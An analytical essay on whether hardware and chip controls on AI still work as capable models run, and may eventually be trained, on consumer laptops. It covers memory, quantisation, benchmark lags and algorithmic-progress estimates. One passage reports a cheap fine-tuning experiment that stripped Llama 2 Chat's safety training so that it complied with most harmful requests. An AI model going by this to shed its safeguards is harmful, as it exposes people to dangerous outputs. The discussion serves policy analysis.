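# Controlling AI through hardware when capable models run on consumer laptops

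## What are hardware controls on AI, and what do they assume?

Hardware controls on AI are measures by which governments monitor or limit AI development through the chips it needs. They are possible because building the strongest models has so far taken thousands of specialised processors in large data centres, which are hard to hide and which only a few companies can supply. But the hardware needed for any given level of ability keeps shrinking. An inspector who visits every large data centre in a country would still miss an equally able model running on a laptop. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a year-end list from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the performance of frontier models (the most capable of their day) reaches consumer hardware within a year.

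How much a consumer laptop weakens hardware controls depends on whether it is used to run a finished model, adapt one or train one from scratch. These tasks place very different demands on a machine, and doing each on a laptop undermines a different part of the case for controlling chips.

### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A rule can apply to the total operations in a training run or to the speed of a cluster, which is a group of chips linked to work as one machine.

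*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for hardware controls, includes figures that show how much computing power it takes to train a large model. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a real training run gets 30% of that. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have taken about 2,100 years on a single H100 and about eleven weeks on ten thousand of them.

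Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. The world total in January 2026 was over 15 million, according to The Decoder's news report *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a request for a recipe. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) to train and only a few to run. Inference still accounts for most AI compute overall, because millions of people use the models.

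Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, as when a law firm trains a general chatbot on its own contracts. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a smaller or cheaper model on the answers. According to the same paper, this can yield comparable capabilities for substantially less compute, possibly little enough to keep the new model outside the rules.

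An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, so a copy fits on an external hard drive.

### Why governments reach for chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. One is that large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and data centres of this kind can cover several football fields and need permits and a power allocation. An owner can make a data centre harder to detect by putting it underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not reveal what the chips are computing.

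Chips are also excludable. Whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that one customer is using at full capacity is unavailable to others. Chips are quantifiable too, because inspectors can count them and each has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. An outsider can use these figures to estimate what size of model a cluster could train.

The last reason is that so few firms make AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the supply chain in late 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated nearly all leading-edge AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made most of the high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's designs made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. The exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips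 in 2025. Its chips come from a separate manufacturing chain that developed after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control than hardware because they are information, which is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. They rate trained models low for detectability and medium for excludability. The medium rating presumably reflects companies that keep their weights on guarded servers, and it no longer applies once the company or a thief publishes the weights. Because governments cannot recall a published model, hardware controls try to influence who has the machines to produce one.

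### Monitoring chips and restricting access to them

Hardware controls come in two kinds, monitoring and access restriction, and a government can have one without the other. With monitoring, it can see who has chips and what they are doing with them. Access restriction determines who gets chips, or how much they may do with them.

For monitoring, a register records where AI chips are and who owns them. Reporting rules require AI developers, and the cloud companies that rent out chips, to declare large training runs. Know-your-customer checks require sellers to identify the real buyer. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on the racks with the records. Chips can also provide evidence about themselves. In one scheme, trusted servers estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds.

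*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) classes inspections and customer checks as established practice, and the response-time method as new but feasible within about a year. Inspections are still not foolproof. The paper cites a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China, then put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

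Export controls restrict access by forbidding the sale of certain chips to certain countries or requiring a licence for it. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened them several times since. Governments can also require developers to get a licence before starting a large training run. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips in the cloud instead. More speculatively, Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that slow down or stop when a regulator does not renew their digital licence, and chips that can connect at full speed to only a small number of other chips.

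In practice, restriction depends on monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Even the low end of the range is enough for many training runs on the scale of GPT-4's.

### What has to be true for this to work

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, state the principle behind all these tools: wherever there is enough capacity to break a rule, that capacity must be controlled. This is practical only if dangerous capability requires a great deal of compute, that compute is concentrated in few places, and the compute threshold (the amount above which a rule applies) stays above what anyone can freely buy.

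The threshold must be high enough to exempt ordinary computers and low enough to catch every dangerous model. Barnett is explicit that a cap on the size of training runs works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and whatever people can train below the threshold remains harmless. If an ordinary computer can produce a dangerous model, no threshold can both exempt ordinary computers and catch every dangerous model.

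The assumption that capability needs compute is well supported for general-purpose models, whose performance on their training objective improves predictably as developers use more compute. But it has never held for every model. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with under 10²³ operations, about two hundred times fewer than GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues use this example to argue that a narrow model with dangerous abilities could escape controls designed for general ones.

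Concentration holds up reasonably well for data-centre chips, with a large remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing the owner is also easier than knowing the building, since the facilities Epoch AI had identified housed only 15% of the chips. (It was looking for very large sites, so a determined search would find more.)

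All of these figures leave out ordinary computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether these chips could also be used to break an agreement. That limit is reasonable for a paper about data centres, but it means that a finding of "most chips accounted for" doesn't cover laptops. The present concentration of chips also may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rival states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects today because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they add that this could change.

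### Three meanings of "on a laptop"

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the training has still happened in a data centre, where a government could have noticed or prevented it. The assumption that dangerous capability needs a lot of compute therefore still holds, but the assumption that the relevant compute sits in few places fails, because millions of homes now have machines that can run the model. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding individual copies would be extremely difficult. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI, but he would let people keep running existing models because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. If a model were catastrophically dangerous, his proposal would require monitoring even small clusters, and he doubts that this could be done at acceptable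 cost.

How well a model performs depends partly on how much compute its user can use for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a regulatory threshold can reach frontier-level results if its operator has it reason at length or generate many attempts at the same problem. This makes thresholds based on training alone less reliable. But a laptop has little compute to spare for extra attempts, so the same weights may be more capable in a data centre than on a laptop. Barnett allows that dangerous amounts of this kind of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

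Adapting a model breaks a different assumption, the one about thresholds, because the person doing it starts from weights that somebody else paid to produce and needs too little additional compute for any tolerable rule to catch. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat. The altered model then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. A threshold low enough to cover $200 worth of computing would also cover a large share of the world's students and small businesses. The experiment is limited as evidence about laptops because the type of GPU is unspecified. It also removed the model's refusals without adding any new skill, so it is strong evidence that safeguards on open weights can be removed cheaply, but weaker evidence that dangerous knowledge can be added cheaply.

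If someone could train a dangerous model from scratch on a laptop, all the assumptions would fail at once, because no stage would involve a large cluster. Barnett describes nearly the same case, in which a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, as the point at which compute-based controls would probably become infeasible. This is a remote prospect at GPT-4's efficiency, since the training run that would take one H100 two millennia would take a laptop even longer. But algorithmic efficiency is improving, which means that reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. The estimates Barnett collects of this decline range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

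Early advocates of hardware controls expected the controls to weaken. Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the limits of their own proposal, and wrote that each year compute becomes "somewhat less governable" as developers get the same performance from fewer, cheaper and more scattered chips. They answered that the most advanced models will keep improving too. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of Sastry and colleagues' longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that as long as extra compute improves capability, the most capable models will probably come from a small number of developers whom governments can reach.

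That answer is persuasive if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but much less so if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice design a pathogen. The compute needed for a fixed ability falls every year, no matter who leads.

Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving consumer hardware out of the controls as far as possible, chiefly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power in the hands of regulators. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so regulating all high-end chips would have meant tracking over a hundred times as many. They accepted that, with consumer hardware exempt, risky capabilities would increasingly be within reach of what they called "ungovernable" compute, and they proposed using governable compute to build defences while it still held an advantage.

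## How capable a model can a consumer laptop run?

A laptop has to hold a model's weights in memory and read them again for each piece of text the model produces. Memory size therefore limits how large a model the laptop can run, and memory speed limits how quickly the model can answer. The memory of top laptops has hardly grown in two years, but the models that fit in it have improved greatly, and on many tests they now score like frontier models from less than a year earlier. These scores somewhat overstate the models' abilities, and most people own laptops with less memory than those used for the widely reported results.

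### Memory and speed

A model's weights take up memory, in bytes, equal to the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers give a model's size as its number of weights, or parameters, and usually publish the weights at 16 bits each. A well-equipped laptop can handle a model with 27 billion weights, but at 16 bits those weights take up 54 GB, more memory than most laptops have. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes up 13.5 GB.

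Storing weights in 4 bits loses precision, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Quantisation software makes up for some of this loss by rescaling the values for each small block of weights and by keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision, so real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”* that Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 55.6 GB in its original form and 16.8 GB in a common 4-bit format.

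The laptop also needs memory for the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word) so that it does not have to compute them again. This cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for supporting software. On those assumptions, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 4-bit model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40 billion. A 16 GB laptop has room for about 13 billion if nothing else is running on it, though this is a slight underestimate because a smaller model also needs a smaller cache. Longer answers leave less room for the model. Models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 16 GB for the cache alone.

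How fast a laptop can run a model depends on its memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the memory delivers per second. To produce one token, an ordinary model uses all of its weights, and the processor has to fetch them from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The number of tokens per second therefore cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. With a bandwidth of 500 GB/s and 13.5 GB of weights, the limit is about 37 tokens per second.

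Willison's 16.8 GB file ran at about 25 tokens a second, so his machine was reading some 430 GB of weights every second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the memory bandwidth of Apple's last three top laptop chips as 400, 546 and 614 GB/s, which is consistent with that rate.

Quantisation eases the limits on both model size and speed, because smaller weights take up less memory and are faster to read. At 16 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate at most about nine tokens a second, even if it fitted in memory.

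A mixture-of-experts design makes a model run faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Large parts of such a model are divided into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The laptop must keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the chosen few. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on a MacBook that runs an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at 8 to 12. On Willison's machine, a 20 GB mixture-of-experts model ran at 103 tokens a second, about four times as fast as the smaller Qwen file.

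Combining the two techniques lets large models fit on a laptop. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. A programmer known as antirez published a version that stores the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8 bits. It takes up 80.8 GB, which fits in the memory of a MacBook with 128 GB.

### The lag behind the frontier

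Epoch AI's claim that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year comes from its August 2025 study. Epoch AI used the memory calculations above to find the largest 4-bit model that would fit on the best gaming card at the time. It then compared the best open-weight models under that size with the best models of any kind on four measures. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro consists of hard questions from many academic subjects. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests into one score. LM Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers.

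For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one line to the leading small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then averaged the distance between them in months. The small models trailed by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. In a typical case from the study's data, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, after OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

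The study found that small models lagged frontier models by about seven months on exam-style questions and about a year in the judgement of users. Summarizing this as "six to twelve months" is slightly misleading, because the three shorter lags are not independent and the Intelligence Index included the other two tests. The gap in user ratings was narrowing, since small models were gaining 125 rating points a year on LM Arena and frontier models were gaining 80.

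Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag may also be longer because Epoch AI took most of its GPQA-Diamond scores for small models from Artificial Analysis, which normally tests models at full precision on rented servers, whereas the models fit on a gaming card only after compression. However, Epoch AI left out models that fit only with more extreme compression or by using some of the computer's ordinary memory. It thinks including them would shorten the lag modestly, though these methods reduce quality or speed.

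For hardware controls, this lag is roughly the time between when a capability first appears in a data centre and when it reaches machines that nobody monitors. The causes Epoch AI gives for the short lag include distillation, better gaming cards and the growing scale of open-weight models.

Epoch AI had not repeated the study by late November 2026, when *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, had no later entry on consumer hardware. The nearest thing to an update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026). By then, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, while the best model scored 57. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. That lag is a single data point, but it agrees with the older study.

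### Two years of the same MacBook

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the open-weight model with the highest Intelligence Index score that would fit in the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale at each of five dates and produce at least five tokens a second. The maximum memory was 128 GB throughout. The best score was 10 in May 2024, with Meta's Llama 3 70B, then 16, 14 and 33, and finally 47 in May 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

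The score of 47 is for the full-precision model running on a server, not the compressed version that fits on the laptop, which averages only about 2.3 bits per weight. The author estimates that 4-bit compression lowers an ordinary model's score by one to three points and that the harsher compression of DeepSeek's model lowers its score slightly more, but gives no test results for either.

The broader finding holds without DeepSeek. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, and deducting the full three points still leaves 43, well above the 33 of October 2025. The model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so the best laptop models no longer need a 128 GB machine. Willison says a computer with 32 GB can run models around this size with plenty of room for other programs.

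The middle of the series has two problems. It shows the best available score falling from 16 to 14 on an unchanged machine, which can't be right because the owner could have kept the older model. It also omits QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. In Epoch AI's data, which use an earlier version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48 and its non-reasoning predecessor scored 26. The jump that the article dates to August 2025 and attributes to mixture-of-experts designs therefore probably began months earlier, when developers trained small models to reason at length.

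The author also converts the rise from 10 to 47 into a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, and projects a score of 75 by May 2027. Neither number deserves much weight, because a model that scores 40 is not twice as capable as one that scores 20, and the scores change whenever Artificial Analysis changes the tests. The AI vendor Qubrid reports 38 for Qwen3.6 27B on a later version of the index, eight points below its earlier score.

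The cost of getting a fixed result is a better measure of the underlying trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices that companies charged to run models between April 2024 and October 2025, along with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. The price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To remove those effects, they divided out the fall in hardware prices and looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because anyone can host them. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, is their estimate of how fast the methods improved.

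That estimate concerns running models, not training them, and it explains how an unchanged laptop can run increasingly capable models. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A data centre can add chips to handle the extra work, but a laptop's owner has to wait longer for each answer.

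### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are much too large for a laptop. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion, so even at 4 bits per parameter their weights would take about 380 GB and 850 GB. How far they trail the best closed models still matters, because it shows how soon a capability becomes available to anyone with a few servers. Laptop models usually reach the same capability later.

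Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models overall from January to May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

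The lag is short partly because of how Epoch AI defined "not significantly better." Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of those recalculations. An open model that is probably still a little worse can pass this test. If the best estimate of the open model's score must be higher than the frontier model's, the lag grows to six months.

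Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading closed companies also do not always release their strongest models, so the comparison may understate the frontier. Epoch AI's later work on single skills also suggests a larger gap. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

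Six to seven months is therefore a safer estimate than four of how far the largest open models lag. Laptop-sized models were further behind in the spring of 2026. In April, the leading open model on the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.1, scored 51, nine points above the laptop-sized Qwen3.5 27B.

### A small test of real work

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a laptop model can carry out a job. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) describes a small test of models as coding agents. A coding agent is a model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Couch asked each model to find certain lines in a project, move them into a new function and call that function from where the lines had been. Each model tried this task ten times, and automatic tests checked whether the code still worked.

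In December 2025, the three models that ran comfortably on his laptop failed every time. In April 2026, two new ones, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B, each succeeded nine times out of ten. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. His MacBook has 48 GB of memory and ran Gemma 4 at 53 tokens a second, slightly faster than he could expect from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the internet.

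Ten attempts at one easy task are enough to show that something changed, but nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The test also does not rank good models, since GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to the minimum, passed only five times. A 30-billion-parameter model had already passed seven times in December, but Couch set it aside as too slow for interactive use. Much of the improvement since then was in doing adequate work on a laptop at a tolerable speed.

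Couch writes that Gemma 4 makes frequent mistakes, needs constant steering, and is far less broadly competent than Anthropic's frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. He also says his laptop is much nicer than the median consumer laptop, and doubts that anything smaller than these two models would make a usable coding agent.

### The strongest laptop-sized models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks open models on a newer scale, the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all of the company's tests. Its November 2026 ranking included these models. The memory figures are calculated with the 4-bit formula and exclude working memory.

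| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest reasoning setting | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 303 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B | Institute of Foundation Models | 36 billion (4 billion per token) | 18 GB | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 15 GB | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 263 |
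| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 262 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 254 |

Alibaba has since released a newer model, Qwen4 35B A3B. Owners of machines with 64 or 128 GB of memory can also choose from the next size up, 40 to 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL highest in that range.

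Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, is the best documented of the small models. At release it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest setting and was one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times its size. On that index, laptop models had almost caught up with the largest open models.

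By November the same model scored 20 because the index had become harder. According to Artificial Analysis, the new tests include many long office, coding and research tasks. In *Qwen3.8 27B*, Artificial Analysis still rates the model well above others of its size, whose median score is 11. But a model that seemed close to the maximum score in August is now far below it, which is a reason to be careful with claims that a laptop model has "matched" a larger one, since they apply only to a particular set of tests.

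The model's high scores also depend on a great deal of reasoning. Qubrid gives the model's August score as 52 at the highest reasoning setting, 44 at medium and 35 with reasoning off. Willison tested a 4-bit version on a small Nvidia desktop computer by having it add pairs of numbers of up to 13 digits and write the answers in words. It got 24% of 5,070 sums right with reasoning off, and 167 out of 169 with reasoning on.

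All that reasoning takes time. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 28.8 minutes per task on its index, using servers that produced 64 tokens a second. At 25 tokens a second, a laptop would take more than an hour to produce the same output. The blog Pedal Assist Coding found that the model, running on a 64 GB Mac desktop, took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet to do some coding work. Willison (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Someone who wants one good answer can leave the laptop running overnight, but thousands of attempts would take too long.

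Reasoning does not fix a small model's weakness in factual knowledge. A small model has fewer weights to store facts in, and it tends to make up what it lacks. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct recall and penalises wrong answers. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, compared with −10 for the GPT-5 settings they matched overall. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, so size helped even within one family. On tasks that require a series of actions, however, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46.

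This uneven profile affects how dangerous a model run at home could be. A model that reasons well but recalls facts poorly is a poor source of specialist knowledge about subjects such as pathogens, and an amateur may not notice a made-up step in its answer. The user can partly compensate by giving the model documents. Poor recall matters less for work in which a computer can check each attempt, such as writing software.

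An ordinary 16 GB laptop cannot comfortably run most of the models in the table. In May 2025 a realistic choice for such a machine was something like Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which Willison (2025) found could summarise short articles and write simple database queries in 4 to 5 GB of memory. K2 Horizon 7B is slightly smaller, and it now scores higher on the Progress Index than Gemma 4 31B, the model that equalled GPT-5's low setting in April. If K2 Horizon performs as well in use as its score suggests, an ordinary laptop is less than eight months behind a well-equipped one. That is far from certain, because the smallest models can store the fewest facts, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how they perform on anything else.

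## When could a capable model be trained on a laptop?

Laptops can now run capable models, but those models were trained in data centres. In a year, a fast laptop could train only a small, weak model from scratch, and it would need about 32,000 years to complete GPT-4's training run. Better methods are reducing that time. Estimates of when a laptop could complete the equivalent of that run in a year range from 2025, which has already passed, to the 2040s, depending on the assumed rate of progress. The slower rates are the better guide for training from scratch on a small machine. People can already adapt a downloaded model on a laptop.

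### What a laptop can train in a year

The standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more, which brings the total to 6. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

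A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of slides on training data, calls this ratio "Chinchilla optimal" after the DeepMind model that made it standard. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N².

Suppose a laptop sustains 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This is generous, because even the RTX 4090, a top desktop gaming card, would sustain only about 2.5 × 10¹³. That estimate combines the card's peak speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, given in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), with the 30% of peak speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for data-centre chips. In a year the laptop would perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train a model with about 2 billion parameters on 46 billion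 tokens. A laptop ten times faster, with about two-thirds of the sustained speed of an H100, could train a model with only 7 billion parameters in that time, because the best model size grows with the square root of the compute budget.

By the same rule, a 27-billion-parameter model of the kind that good laptops run would take about 140 laptop-years to train. In practice it would take much longer, because developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The extra text improves a small model without making it slower to run.

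Memory is the other barrier. Running a finished model takes as little as half a byte per parameter, but training one in the usual way takes about 16 bytes. The weight and its gradient (the adjustment computed from the latest text) take 2 bytes each, a high-precision copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages of past gradients take 8. Training 30 billion parameters therefore takes about 480 GB, nearly four times the memory of the largest MacBook. The 2-billion-parameter model needs under 40 GB, and the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 115 GB, which almost fills a 128 GB machine before any intermediate results are stored. Programmers can save memory by keeping the averages at lower precision or on disk, though this usually makes training slower or less stable, so memory is a less rigid limit than compute.

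In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, costing $73. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. If the H100s ran at 30% of their peak, the same training would take the laptop about 15 days. So a laptop can already train a language model from scratch, but only to the level of GPT-2, which wrote fluent paragraphs but had little practical use.

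### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

How soon a laptop can do better depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers can't measure this rate directly, because each year's models differ from the last in size, data and design at once. They have to infer it from past models, and their methods give estimates that vary by a factor of twenty.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the compute needed to train a model falls. It uses data from 230 models to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. According to this equation, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year.

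That equation assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date, which they are not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability on tests instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model, and assumed that

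capability = k × log(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

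Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of fourfold progress a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale of training, which they lacked the data to test.

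A simpler method, which Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that minimum falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it falls about 16-fold a year using the median across levels, and about 60-fold using a weighted average. The 60-fold figure is the top of the range that Barnett collected. The average is fragile because each line is based on a handful of models, and one line implies a 30,000-fold fall per year.

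The lines on a graph show catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match what an existing frontier model can do. This is also a broader measure than the other two estimates use. It includes distilled models and models that score well partly because they reason at length. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models, though developers often do not disclose which models are distilled.

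Estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's review of them gives a guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though its author says the guess might change from day to day.

### The laptop dates

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the laptop about 32,000 years. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by a factor of r each year, it will take log(32,000)/log(r) years before the laptop could complete the training in one year. The dates below count from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and assume that the laptop never improves.

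| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | One-year run possible | On a laptop ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | Around the start of 2029 | Late 2027 |
| 16-fold | Catch-up progress, median | End of 2026 | Early 2026 |
| 60-fold | Catch-up progress, weighted average | September 2025 | Early 2025 |

At the fastest rate, someone could have started the run in September 2025 and had a model as good as GPT-4 a year later. No widely known model meets that description.

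The 60-fold figure is an average across capability levels, which helps to explain the miss. The requirement fell fastest at higher levels that models had reached more recently, and these raised the average. At the level GPT-4 had just passed, the requirement fell about ninefold a year. On that trend, matching GPT-4 in July 2025 would still have taken around 200 laptop-years.

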